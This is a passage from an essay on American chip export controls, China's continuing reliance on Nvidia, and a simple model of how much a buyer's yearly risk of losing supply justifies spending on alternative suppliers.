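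That supplier doesn't exist yet on the necessary scale. Just Security cited reports in 2025 that China's main chip manufacturer would make about 400,000 Huawei AI chips that year, probably too few for China itself. According to TechSpot, China's leading AI companies still relied heavily on Nvidia in November 2026 to develop their best models, especially in the early stages of training. By then they had been under American export controls for four years, and their government was determined to replace foreign chips. Buyers can evidently remain dependent on a supplier through a long series of threats and cut-offs.

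The credibility of American threats may not last indefinitely. Analysts cited by AVweb expect China to speed up its work on aircraft engines after the 2025 ban. The phone that led Congress to demand the end of Huawei's licenses contained a processor that the company could once only have bought abroad. Substitutes take years to develop, so American threats can remain strong after buyers have decided to escape them, and may not visibly fail until a decade after that decision.

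How much a buyer will pay for an alternative depends on *b*, here its yearly risk of losing supply even if it keeps its promises. A company that would lose $210 million could reasonably spend up to *b* × $210 million a year to protect itself. At a 1 percent risk, that is about $2 million, hardly enough to start rewriting its software for another chip. At 10 percent it is $21 million, which might pay for a second supplier. Punishing only companies that break their conditions would keep *b* low and give honest buyers little reason to leave. A Malaysian cloud company whose servers Nvidia held back in November 2026, regardless of whether it had Chinese customers, has good reason to assume a risk of 10 percent.
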